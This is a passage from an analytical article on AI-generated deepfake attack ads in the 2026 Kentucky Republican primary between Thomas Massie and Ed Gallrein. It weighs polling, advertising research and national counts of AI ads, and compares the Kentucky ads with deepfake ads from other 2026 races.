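| Quantus | May 11–12 | 908 | 48% | 43% | 8% |
| Quantus, with leaners | May 11–12 | 908 | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Big Data Poll, undecided voters pushed to choose | April 3–7 | 433 | 48% | 52% | – |
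| Big Data Poll, undecided voters pushed to choose | May 16–18 | 587 | 50% | 50% | – |
| Result | May 19 | | 54.9% | 45.1% | |

LINK nky (2026) reported a swing of nearly 17 points toward Gallrein between the two Quantus polls. That figure compares April results without leaners (undecided voters who say which way they lean) to May results with them. With leaners excluded from both polls, Massie went from 9 points ahead to 5 behind, a swing of 14.

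Massie's support fell by only about 4 points in that time, while Gallrein's rose by 10. Much of Gallrein's gain could therefore have come from people who were undecided in April, many of whom may have known little about him until then.

Big Data Poll found a much smaller change, from a 4-point Massie lead to a tie. The firms also disagreed about undecided voters. In the May Quantus poll, these voters leaned toward Gallrein by more than two to one. In one of Big Data Poll's mid-May surveys, reported by the Miami Herald, Gallrein led 43.7% to 43%, but Massie led 50.2% to 49.8% after the firm pressed undecided voters to choose.

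Quantus came closer to the result, which is a reason to trust its May poll but a weaker reason to trust its April one. Big Data Poll's last survey understated Gallrein's share by 5 points. If its April survey understated his share by the same amount, Gallrein was already slightly ahead a month before the hotel ad came out.

### Why the polls can't isolate the hotel ad

No firm is known to have published a poll between April 7 and the ad's release around May 4, so the May polls would look the same even if Gallrein made all of his gains in April.

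The samples were also small, so by a standard calculation the true swing between the two Quantus polls could have been anywhere from about 4 to 25 points. Chance alone could easily have produced Big Data Poll's 4-point change. Every public poll of the race came from a Republican-aligned firm, so no nonpartisan survey is available to check them against.

Even perfect daily polls could not have separated the ads' effect from that of everything else happening in the race. Trump was attacking Massie throughout. MAGA KY, United Democracy Project and the Republican Jewish Coalition were running conventional ads, and MAGA KY greatly increased its advertising just as the hotel ad came out. Gallrein skipped the only televised debate on the day the hotel ad became news. The battlefield ad also ran in this period, and Gallrein gained anyway, but that doesn't prove the ad failed, since he might have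 gained more without it.

According to LINK nky, prediction market traders gave Massie a 70% to 79% chance of winning for much of April and early May. Gallrein became the favorite for the first time on May 13, when Quantus released its second poll, but Massie was the favorite again the next day. The traders evidently reacted to the poll and did not treat the hotel ad as a turning point. Their bets are limited evidence about Kentucky voters, though, since they were only guessing and got the result wrong.

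### How many people saw the ads?

There are no public figures for how often either ad aired, what it cost or how many people watched it.

Several published totals do not show how much was spent on the AI ads alone. WKMS reported that MAGA KY had spent $4.5 million on attack ads against Massie, but that total went back to the summer of 2025 and included conventional ads. *Winner selection*, an anonymous web article about AI commercials, mistakenly describes nearly $2 million of spending by Kentucky 4th PAC, which was on the other side, as the cost of "AI-driven attacks", when the PAC was also paying for mail in those weeks.

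Commercial tracking firms probably have better numbers. They record the date, time and station of each ad on broadcast television, and AdImpact estimates the spending on individual ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) uses those estimates to add up the cost of AI ads nationally but gives no figures for single ads. With airing records, researchers could at least check whether Massie did worse in the parts of the district where the hotel ad ran most. This test would be weak, because MAGA KY may have bought the most airtime where Massie was already struggling.

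According to *Winner selection*, AdImpact's political account posted the hotel ad on X on May 4, Massie's campaign account reshared it, and Marjorie Taylor Greene and national news outlets then spread it further. Most of the people who saw it this way presumably lived outside the district and could not vote in the primary. The battlefield ad got much less attention, and its online audience is unknown.

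### How much do political ads move voters?

In *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and an ad seldom changes that.

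Voters in the Kentucky primary couldn't use party labels to choose, because both candidates were Republicans. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have to look for other information. But most of their evidence came from canvassing, phone calls and mail, and little came from television.

In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, seeing an ad changed how people said they would vote by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The effects were about as small during the primaries as in the general election.

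An effect of that size on every Kentucky primary voter would have moved about 740 votes. The hotel ad would have needed about seven times that effect to change the winner.

The hotel ad could have been more powerful than average. The 2016 ads were about presidential candidates, and almost everyone already had an opinion of them, whereas many Kentucky voters were still learning about Gallrein. The participants also saw an ad only once, while MAGA KY could show its ad repeatedly. But the hotel ad was about Massie, whom voters had long known, and it gave them no information about Gallrein. It also competed with many other ads. The two sides spent about $350 for every vote cast, so people in the district had heard the case against Massie many times before they saw the hotel ad.

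The timing favored MAGA KY. During Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 reelection campaign, Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily his television ads ran in different markets. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the ads strongly affected voters' preferences but that the effect faded quickly. An ad released two weeks before a vote and repeated until the end has less time to wear off than one from the previous summer. The battlefield ad came out about six weeks before the primary, so any effect it had was more likely to have faded unless Kentucky 4th PAC kept running it.

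Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reached a similar conclusion about AI ads in the November midterms. This is only indirect evidence about the primary, since most voters in November could vote for their party's candidate.

### Did the hotel ad backfire on Gallrein?

Massie had predicted that the ads might cause a backlash. If they did, it was too small for him to win, though Gallrein might have won by more without it.

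Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reviewed the research on negative campaigning in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007). They found that attacks are memorable and tend to make people think worse of the target, but that people also think worse of the attacker. Overall, they found no good evidence that going negative wins votes.

*Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* (2012), by Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov, found that an attack ad was more effective on balance when it came from an unknown outside group than when it came from the opposing candidate, because viewers were less inclined to punish the candidate who benefited. Both Kentucky ads came from super PACs of this kind, although Massie's supporters tried hard to tie the hotel ad to Gallrein and his donors.

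The use of AI could have added to the backlash. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that distrust of AI is something "both right and left seem to agree on". But Republicans distrust it less. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a May survey by Siena University and The New York Times in which 27% of Republicans called AI mostly bad and 22% mostly good, compared with 42% and 14% of Democrats. Democrats, who were more likely to object to the use of AI, could not vote in Kentucky's closed Republican primary.

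#### Did it help Massie raise money?

The hotel ad may have brought Massie donations. FiftyPlusOne speculates that campaigns make AI videos less to persuade voters than to go viral among existing supporters, which can bring in money. Much of the hotel ad's viral attention came from people defending Massie. *Winner selection* mentions a fundraising response but gives no amount.

Campaign finance reports suggest that Massie's campaign raised or borrowed more than $2 million after April 29. It had spent $5.8 million by then and had $608,000 left, but its total spending reached nearly $9 million. Some donors may have given because the ad angered them, but candidates in close races usually raise a lot in the final weeks, and Massie was also asking people to help him fight billionaires. NOTUS' figures on his many small donors stop in April, so they can't show whether the ad brought in the later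 money.

### What did people blame for Massie's defeat?

Few commentators said outright that the hotel ad beat Massie. Salon came close in a commentary on AI and politics, noting that he lost after the ad targeted him. It offered no other evidence of a link, and it left the question open with the phrase "whatever role the ad played in the race's outcome". Salon also wrote that the ad came "soon after" Trump's endorsement of Gallrein, but the two were more than six months apart.

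NOTUS emphasized money from outside the district, along with Trump's hold on the party. It had much better data than Salon because it analyzed campaign finance records, which show who paid for the campaign but not which votes the money won. The two sides spent nearly the same amount, though the money probably helped Gallrein more because he was an unknown challenger who needed voters to hear of him.

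The case for Trump's influence is stronger than the case for a single ad because it could also explain why other Republicans who crossed him lost in the same month as Massie. The Washington Examiner's *Thomas Massie race sets House primary spending record* (2026) noted that Trump-backed candidates had just defeated nearly all of the Republican state senators he targeted in Indiana. Three days before Massie's defeat, Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted to convict Trump in an impeachment trial, lost his own primary with less than 25% of the vote.

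Trump endorsed Gallrein in October and campaigned with him in March, but Massie still led both April polls, so the endorsement was not enough by itself, at least at first. Stephen Voss, the University of Kentucky political scientist, told the Miami Herald before the vote that the district was "relatively safe territory" for a Republican resisting Trump. The endorsement probably helped Gallrein more as more voters learned of it from advertising. In its analysis of the May poll, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Trump-Backed Challenger Leads Thomas Massie in New GOP Primary Poll* (2026), Quantus also described a race shaped by Trump's endorsement, outside spending and Massie's independent reputation.

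In his ABC interview before the vote, Massie said he was more worried about the billionaires' money than about "the president's tweets". PBS NewsHour reported that on election night he said voters seemed to want someone who would "go along to get along", but that young people were still with him. He later told NBC that the AI videos had worked on older voters. His claim would fit an age divide, but no exit poll is known to have measured one, and older Republicans could have preferred Gallrein because they liked Trump. Massie also had a reason to favor this explanation, since it is easier for a defeated politician to say that a fake video fooled his voters than that they knowingly chose his opponent.

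The winning side credited Trump, who posted a picture of himself with Gallrein and the words "Endorsed by President Trump!" In a roughly five-minute victory speech, Gallrein promised to advance the president's agenda and compared campaigning to a "contact sport". He is not reported to have mentioned either AI ad.

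## How typical were the Kentucky ads of the 2026 campaign?

Political advertisers spent more than $137 million on 220 ads made at least partly with AI in the 2026 campaign through October 11. Republicans and their allies paid for most of the ads, and most had no AI label. The spending figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), part of a series by political scientists who track election advertising.

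The Kentucky ads were fairly typical of that group. They attacked an opponent, showed him doing something he never did, and came from groups on the Republican side. The race was unusual because outside groups backing two candidates of the same party used deepfakes against each other's candidate.

### How researchers count AI ads

The project lists an ad if it has an AI label, if a news outlet or the tracking firm AdImpact has reported that it contains AI-generated material, or if project staff suspect AI and the team confirms it. The spending figures are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads on television, streaming services and websites, not including production costs.

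| Count published in 2026 | Ads | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign.

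The growth during 2026 was real, but the table may exaggerate it. The May count, published in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), relied mainly on labels and news reports because the project's staff had only just started checking ads themselves. By September they were also finding ads that nobody had labeled or written about, which would raise the total and lower the share with labels even if advertisers had not changed their habits. Still, 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first run since the start of April, when both Kentucky ads came out.

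These totals are all undercounts. Erika Franklin Fowler, one of the project's directors, said it would be hard to tell that some of the ads used AI if they weren't labeled. Researchers are much more likely to notice a congressman in a fake love affair than an AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage, so the list probably overrepresents deepfakes. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), summarizing a New York Times analysis, reported that nearly half of the 220 ads showed AI versions of real politicians.

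After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) repeated a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter. The Wesleyan project is not known to have published a final count under its own name. Deck also wrote that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. That is hard to reconcile with the October figure of 81%, because Republicans would have had to release nearly 200 more ads in the last weeks while nobody else released any. The 90% may refer to spending, since Republicans accounted for 88% of spending in October.

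Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $187 million spent on known AI ads was less than 3% of that.

### What other AI ads showed

The table compares the Kentucky ads with some of the better-known examples from other races. "Not reported" means news accounts of the ad don't mention whether it had a label.

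| Ad | Real people shown | What the makers invented | AI label | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel ad, Kentucky | Thomas Massie, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar | An affair | Yes, in small type | MAGA KY, a super PAC |
| Battlefield ad, Kentucky | Ed Gallrein, Donald Trump | Flight from a rally and a battle | None apparent | Kentucky 4th PAC, a super PAC |
| Dancing ad, Texas | John Cornyn, Jasmine Crockett | A night of dancing | Not reported | Ken Paxton's campaign |
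| "Love Shack" ad, Texas | Ken Paxton | A party with alleged mistresses | Not reported | John Cornyn's campaign |
| Old posts ad, Texas | James Talarico | A reading of posts he really wrote | Yes, in small type | National Republican Senatorial Committee |
| Beauty ad, Georgia | Jon Ossoff | Beauty treatments | None | Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC |
| Carnival ad, Maryland | None in the AI shot | Men in suits throwing golden basketballs | Not reported | Harry Dunn, a Democratic House candidate |
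| Batman ad, Los Angeles | Spencer Pratt, Karen Bass | A superhero story | Not reported | Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor |

All of these ads contain something false, but a viewer who took them at face value would be misled about quite different things.

#### Invented conduct

The hotel ad and the scene of Gallrein hurrying away from a Trump rally belong with ads that show a real person in an event that never took place. A viewer fooled by such an ad forms a false belief about what the candidate did.

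The hotel ad most resembles the dancing ad, which Paxton, the Texas attorney general, posted in January 2026 while challenging Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary. It used AI to show Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Dallas. Paxton explained that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner" (Texas Tribune, 2026). His ad turned a figure of speech about working with a Democrat into a night out with her, and MAGA KY did much the same to Massie less than four months later. Crockett's campaign complained that Paxton was attacking bipartisanship, "something that most voters appreciate", though Republican primary voters may have valued it less.

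Other sponsors also put their target next to somebody the audience already dislikes, which campaigns have long done with ordinary photographs. In Oklahoma, a group called Make Oklahoma Great Again bought more than $200,000 of television time for an unlabeled ad that showed Hillary Clinton cheek to cheek with the Democrat running for governor, Raw Story reported. In Maine, a deepfake showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

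Cornyn answered Paxton with an ad set to music in the style of the B-52s, the band that recorded "Love Shack". It looks similar to the hotel ad, but MAGA KY used adultery as a metaphor for disloyalty, while Cornyn drew attention to allegations that Paxton had actually been unfaithful.

The beauty ads against Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, also started from a reported expense, his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. The ads exaggerated it with fake footage of him receiving treatments and mocked him for having "a lot to cover up". Massie, by contrast, had no reported relationship with the two congresswomen for MAGA KY to exaggerate. Ossoff called for the ad to come down immediately, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Georgia law did not require a label.

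Some sponsors also invented speech for their opponents. One Paxton ad in the general election showed Talarico, the Democratic nominee, drawing in a Bible with a crayon while reciting a creation story with "six genders". In Pennsylvania, an ad by Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, showed a fake Governor Josh Shapiro saying that he helped data centers after taking their money. The fake Shapiro also says that AI made the ad. In the two Kentucky ads, the lines reporters quoted come from a narrator, and neither candidate is reported to speak.

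#### Real words in a fake performance

In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, including one from 2021 that called "radicalized White men" the greatest domestic threat in the country, but he had never read them on camera.

This makes the ad easier to defend than the hotel ad, and easier to answer, because Talarico could explain a post, put it in context or withdraw it. But an actor's delivery can change what a text seems to mean, and AI gives the sponsor control over the delivery. The Express Tribune (2026) described a moment when a voice whispers "white men" and the fake Talarico responds, "So true. So true." That response was apparently added for the ad, so not all the words were his. The label was in easy-to-miss type in the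 lower right-hand corner.

Neither Kentucky group tried this approach. MAGA KY had suitable material, because Massie had often explained publicly why he opposed Trump's budget bill. A fake Massie reading those explanations would still have been a deepfake, but voters could have checked the words.

#### Open fantasy

Pratt, a former reality television star, appeared in an ad as a Batman-like hero saving Los Angeles from Mayor Karen Bass, who was made to look like the Joker. The Washington Times counted it among several AI-generated ads that had shaken up the mayor's race. Viewers don't need a label to know that the events are fictional. The same is true of Dunn's carnival ad, in which men throwing basketballs wear suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC", and of an ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which the Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to pay children.

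The pro-Massie ad with a Trump-haired elephant clearly belongs in this group. In the battlefield ad, the foxhole scene comes close, but the rally scene could pass for news footage. One ad can therefore mix fantasy with a believable fabrication, and viewers who laugh at the fantasy may not question the fabrication.

An obviously staged scene can also carry a misleading accusation. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released six AI ads mocking Talarico within several days in June. In one, he wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Most viewers would realize he hadn't filmed it, but they might well think the lyrics represented his views. Tuquero (2026) criticized the ads for this in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*.

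Axios reported that Crockett used AI to make a crowd look bigger in one of her own ads. This is the most deceptive Democratic example, and few people would think to doubt it, perhaps because it didn't embarrass an opponent. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* described AI as almost exclusively a tool for attack ads. That is true of the famous cases, but attack ads may be more likely to become famous.

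### Why most of the ads were Republican

Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan project's directors, attributes the gap mainly to the parties' voters. He argued in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) that campaigns are cautious about new techniques because they worry how their own supporters will react. Republican leaders have promoted AI, so their voters are more likely to be neutral or favorable toward it. Democrats want to regulate AI and would look hypocritical if they relied on it. Talarico made avoiding AI a selling point in an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI."

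The White House's example probably mattered too. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the White House's digital team set the tone by posting AI-generated images and videos that praised Trump and mocked his critics.

The AI ads that Republicans ran against one another in Kentucky, Texas and Georgia count toward the party gap, as do their ads against the Democrats Ossoff and Talarico.

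### Why the practice spread so quickly

AI has made ads cheaper to produce, though nobody has good figures on how much cheaper. David Martin, co-founder of the advertising technology firm Adwave, told The Washington Times that a television ad used to cost $10,000 to $15,000 to make, and could now cost as little as $50 and be ready the next morning. This vendor's claim may be roughly right for a simple local commercial, but it doesn't establish what a detailed deepfake of three members of Congress costs.

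Cheaper production also can't explain much of the $137 million. The average ad in the October count had about $620,000 of airtime, and a $15,000 saving on production would equal a little more than 2% of that. For a super PAC with millions to spend, speed and the freedom to show invented scenes were probably worth more. MAGA KY could not have filmed Massie at dinner with Omar and Ocasio-Cortez, and lookalike actors would have been less convincing. Low costs matter more to candidates for mayor or sheriff, and to campaigns that want to release many videos. Blakeman posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October.

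Press coverage also gives sponsors more viewers for their money. Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on its campaign against Talarico, and the singing ad drew millions of views online. Reporters have good reason to cover a deepfake of a Senate candidate, but their coverage shows it to people the sponsor never paid to reach. Coverage also spread the hotel ad, as did people who condemned it.

The legal risk was small. No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads, and most states with rules require only a label. Texas prohibits some election deepfakes, but its Senate race still became one of the main places where they appeared.

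Campaigns adopted the technique without much evidence that it wins elections. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, lost heavily in November. The ads may have helped some of them lose by less, but too many other things affected those races to tell from the results whether the ads worked. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had plenty more to try.

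### The consultants' defense

Political consultants object to treating every use of AI as a deepfake. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that work is routine, such as drafting scripts, analyzing data and writing fundraising emails. Julie Sweet, the association's director of advocacy, argues that labels can make honest ads look untrustworthy. The association wants a federal law that would override state rules and require labels only for "deceptive" AI content.

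This argument is reasonable for an AI-generated handshake, and people may stop noticing labels if they appear on everything. The federal rule would also spare campaigns from following dozens of state laws, though it would remove the stricter state laws.

It is a poor defense of the Kentucky ads. In a different survey, by the association's own foundation, 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said. Voters would presumably feel the same about an invented affair. Sweet summed up voters' message as "Don't use AI to deceive me or dupe me", and by that standard the hotel ad and the rally scene would both need clear labels.

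The sponsors of some ads go further and argue that a fabricated scene can express a documented truth. In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards such as "Celebrate 9/11". The group said the ad was "grounded in" his public statements and in reporting about him and people associated with his campaign. It disclosed the use of AI in writing and aloud, much more prominently than MAGA KY did. A supporter of the hotel ad could similarly point to Massie's real votes with Democrats. But the more an accusation depends on the record, the easier it should be to show that record, and neither ad needed invented footage to do so.

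Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, blames deception rather than AI and doubts that labels alone will solve the problem. The Kentucky ads partly support his view, because MAGA KY had already misrepresented Massie's positions in conventional ads.

### What set Kentucky apart

Other races had some of the same features. Cornyn and Paxton used AI against each other in a Republican primary. In Georgia's Republican primary for governor, Brad Raffensperger ran AI-generated footage of his opponents firing guns wildly and fighting with padded poles, and Burt Jones later showed his runoff opponent, Rick Jackson, shoveling money into a furnace. But the candidates or their campaigns put out those ads.

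Outside groups also made many deepfakes, usually to attack a candidate of the other party. Senate Leadership Fund did so in Georgia and Front Line Action in Michigan. In Kentucky's neighboring 6th district, No Going Back PAC used deepfakes of the Democratic House candidate Zach Dembo, who said he had not expected his opponents "to lie about my appearance". MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, backed No Going Back PAC and had also given money to MAGA KY.

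The Massie–Gallrein race combined the two. Each candidate benefited from a deepfake of his Republican opponent that he had not released and could not withdraw. Paxton and Cornyn had to answer for their own ads, while Massie and Gallrein could each condemn the ad against him and leave a super PAC to answer for the ad against his opponent. Their supporters also could not attack the opponent's party, which may be why both groups used their deepfakes to illustrate the same charge, that the opponent had betrayed Trump.

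The amount of outside money made this arrangement more likely. Between May 11 and 24, which included the last eight days before the primary, outside groups paid for 77% of the $9.6 million of advertising in the district. That share was not unusual for an expensive House race, but the $9.6 million total was nearly three times the total in the next most expensive race.

### The entry in the OECD's incident monitor

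The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, classifies the Kentucky case as an "AI incident", meaning an event in which an AI system has already contributed to harm. Events where harm is only possible are classified as "hazards". The entry lists damage to reputation and to the public interest.

An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for its classification, and the OECD asks readers not to treat the information as its official view. This caution is justified because the reasons present defamation of Massie as an established harm, although no court has considered the question, and omit the ad against Gallrein. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an earlier entry on the NRSC's videos, similarly asserts that the ads were eroding voters' trust. The monitor is useful for finding cases like Kentucky's, but its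 "incident" label doesn't measure how many voters an ad misled.
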